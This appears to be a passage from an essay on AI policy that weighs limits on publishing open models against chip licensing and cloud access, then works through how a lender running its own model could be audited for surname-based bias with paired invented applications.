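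People who favour limits on open models reply that a malicious user can strip the safeguards and escape accountability. A government can also relax a restriction that proves too strict, but it can't recall a dangerous model once it has been published.

Gomes's evidence supports his concern about dependence on foreign companies better than it supports his remedy. To show that prohibitions lead people to use AI secretly, he cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those tools were public chatbots used at work, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if open models were harder to get. The smuggling case shows that people also evade controls on chips. He himself notes that compressed versions of open models now run on consumer hardware, which a scheme for data centre chips wouldn't cover.

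Chip controls could therefore replace publication limits only for models too large to run on ordinary computers, and only once most of the chips able to run them had the controls. A developer deciding this year whether to publish a model with dangerous abilities can't count on either condition being met. Gomes also says no single layer of control is enough. He describes an intermediate policy that combines restricted models with monitored, subsidised cloud access. He thinks some people would still evade it, but it needs no new chips, and a university without its own data centre could start using it much sooner.

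Chip licences would also give their issuer the power to disable customers' chips by refusing to renew the licences. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic partly because it feared that a supplier might disable a system during a war. Other governments would have the same reason to avoid chips that need licences from an American company or agency, and might buy less capable ones elsewhere. An international issuer might reassure them, but the US and China would first have to agree on one.

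### A lender with its own model

If the lender closes its account with the provider and runs an open model on a server in its own building, little changes for rule A, because the ledger can still require an officer's signature for every refusal.

For rule B, the lender loses the provider's classifiers and logs. An honest lender can replace them by putting its gateway in front of the new server, so that only the loan system can reach the model, with fixed templates and no surnames. With access to the model's internal activity, the lender could also train a probe to detect when the model is inferring an applicant's ethnicity, if it could collect enough labelled examples. No outside provider offers this for that purpose. Applicants' payslips would also stay in the building.

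A dishonest lender would leave all this out, and nobody outside would see the difference. Controls on computing power wouldn't help either, because the lender is a properly identified customer using a modest number of chips in a permitted country. A model lock could stop the analyst from taking a working copy home, provided the key stayed on the server, but she could still download another model that has no lock.

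A regulator could examine the lender's decisions instead of its software. It could send the lender 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the surname. Suppose the lender gives the same answer to both applications in 440 pairs and refuses just one in the other 60. If surnames played no part, each group of surnames should get about 30 of those refusals, with a standard deviation of

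√60 / 2 ≈ 3.9

If one group got 42, that would be about three standard deviations above the expected number, which is strong evidence that surnames influence the decisions. The test needs no cooperation from the loan system and works whether the lender uses an open model, a closed one or none. It wouldn't catch an analyst who asks about ethnicity out of curiosity and then ignores the answer, although that breaks rule B too.
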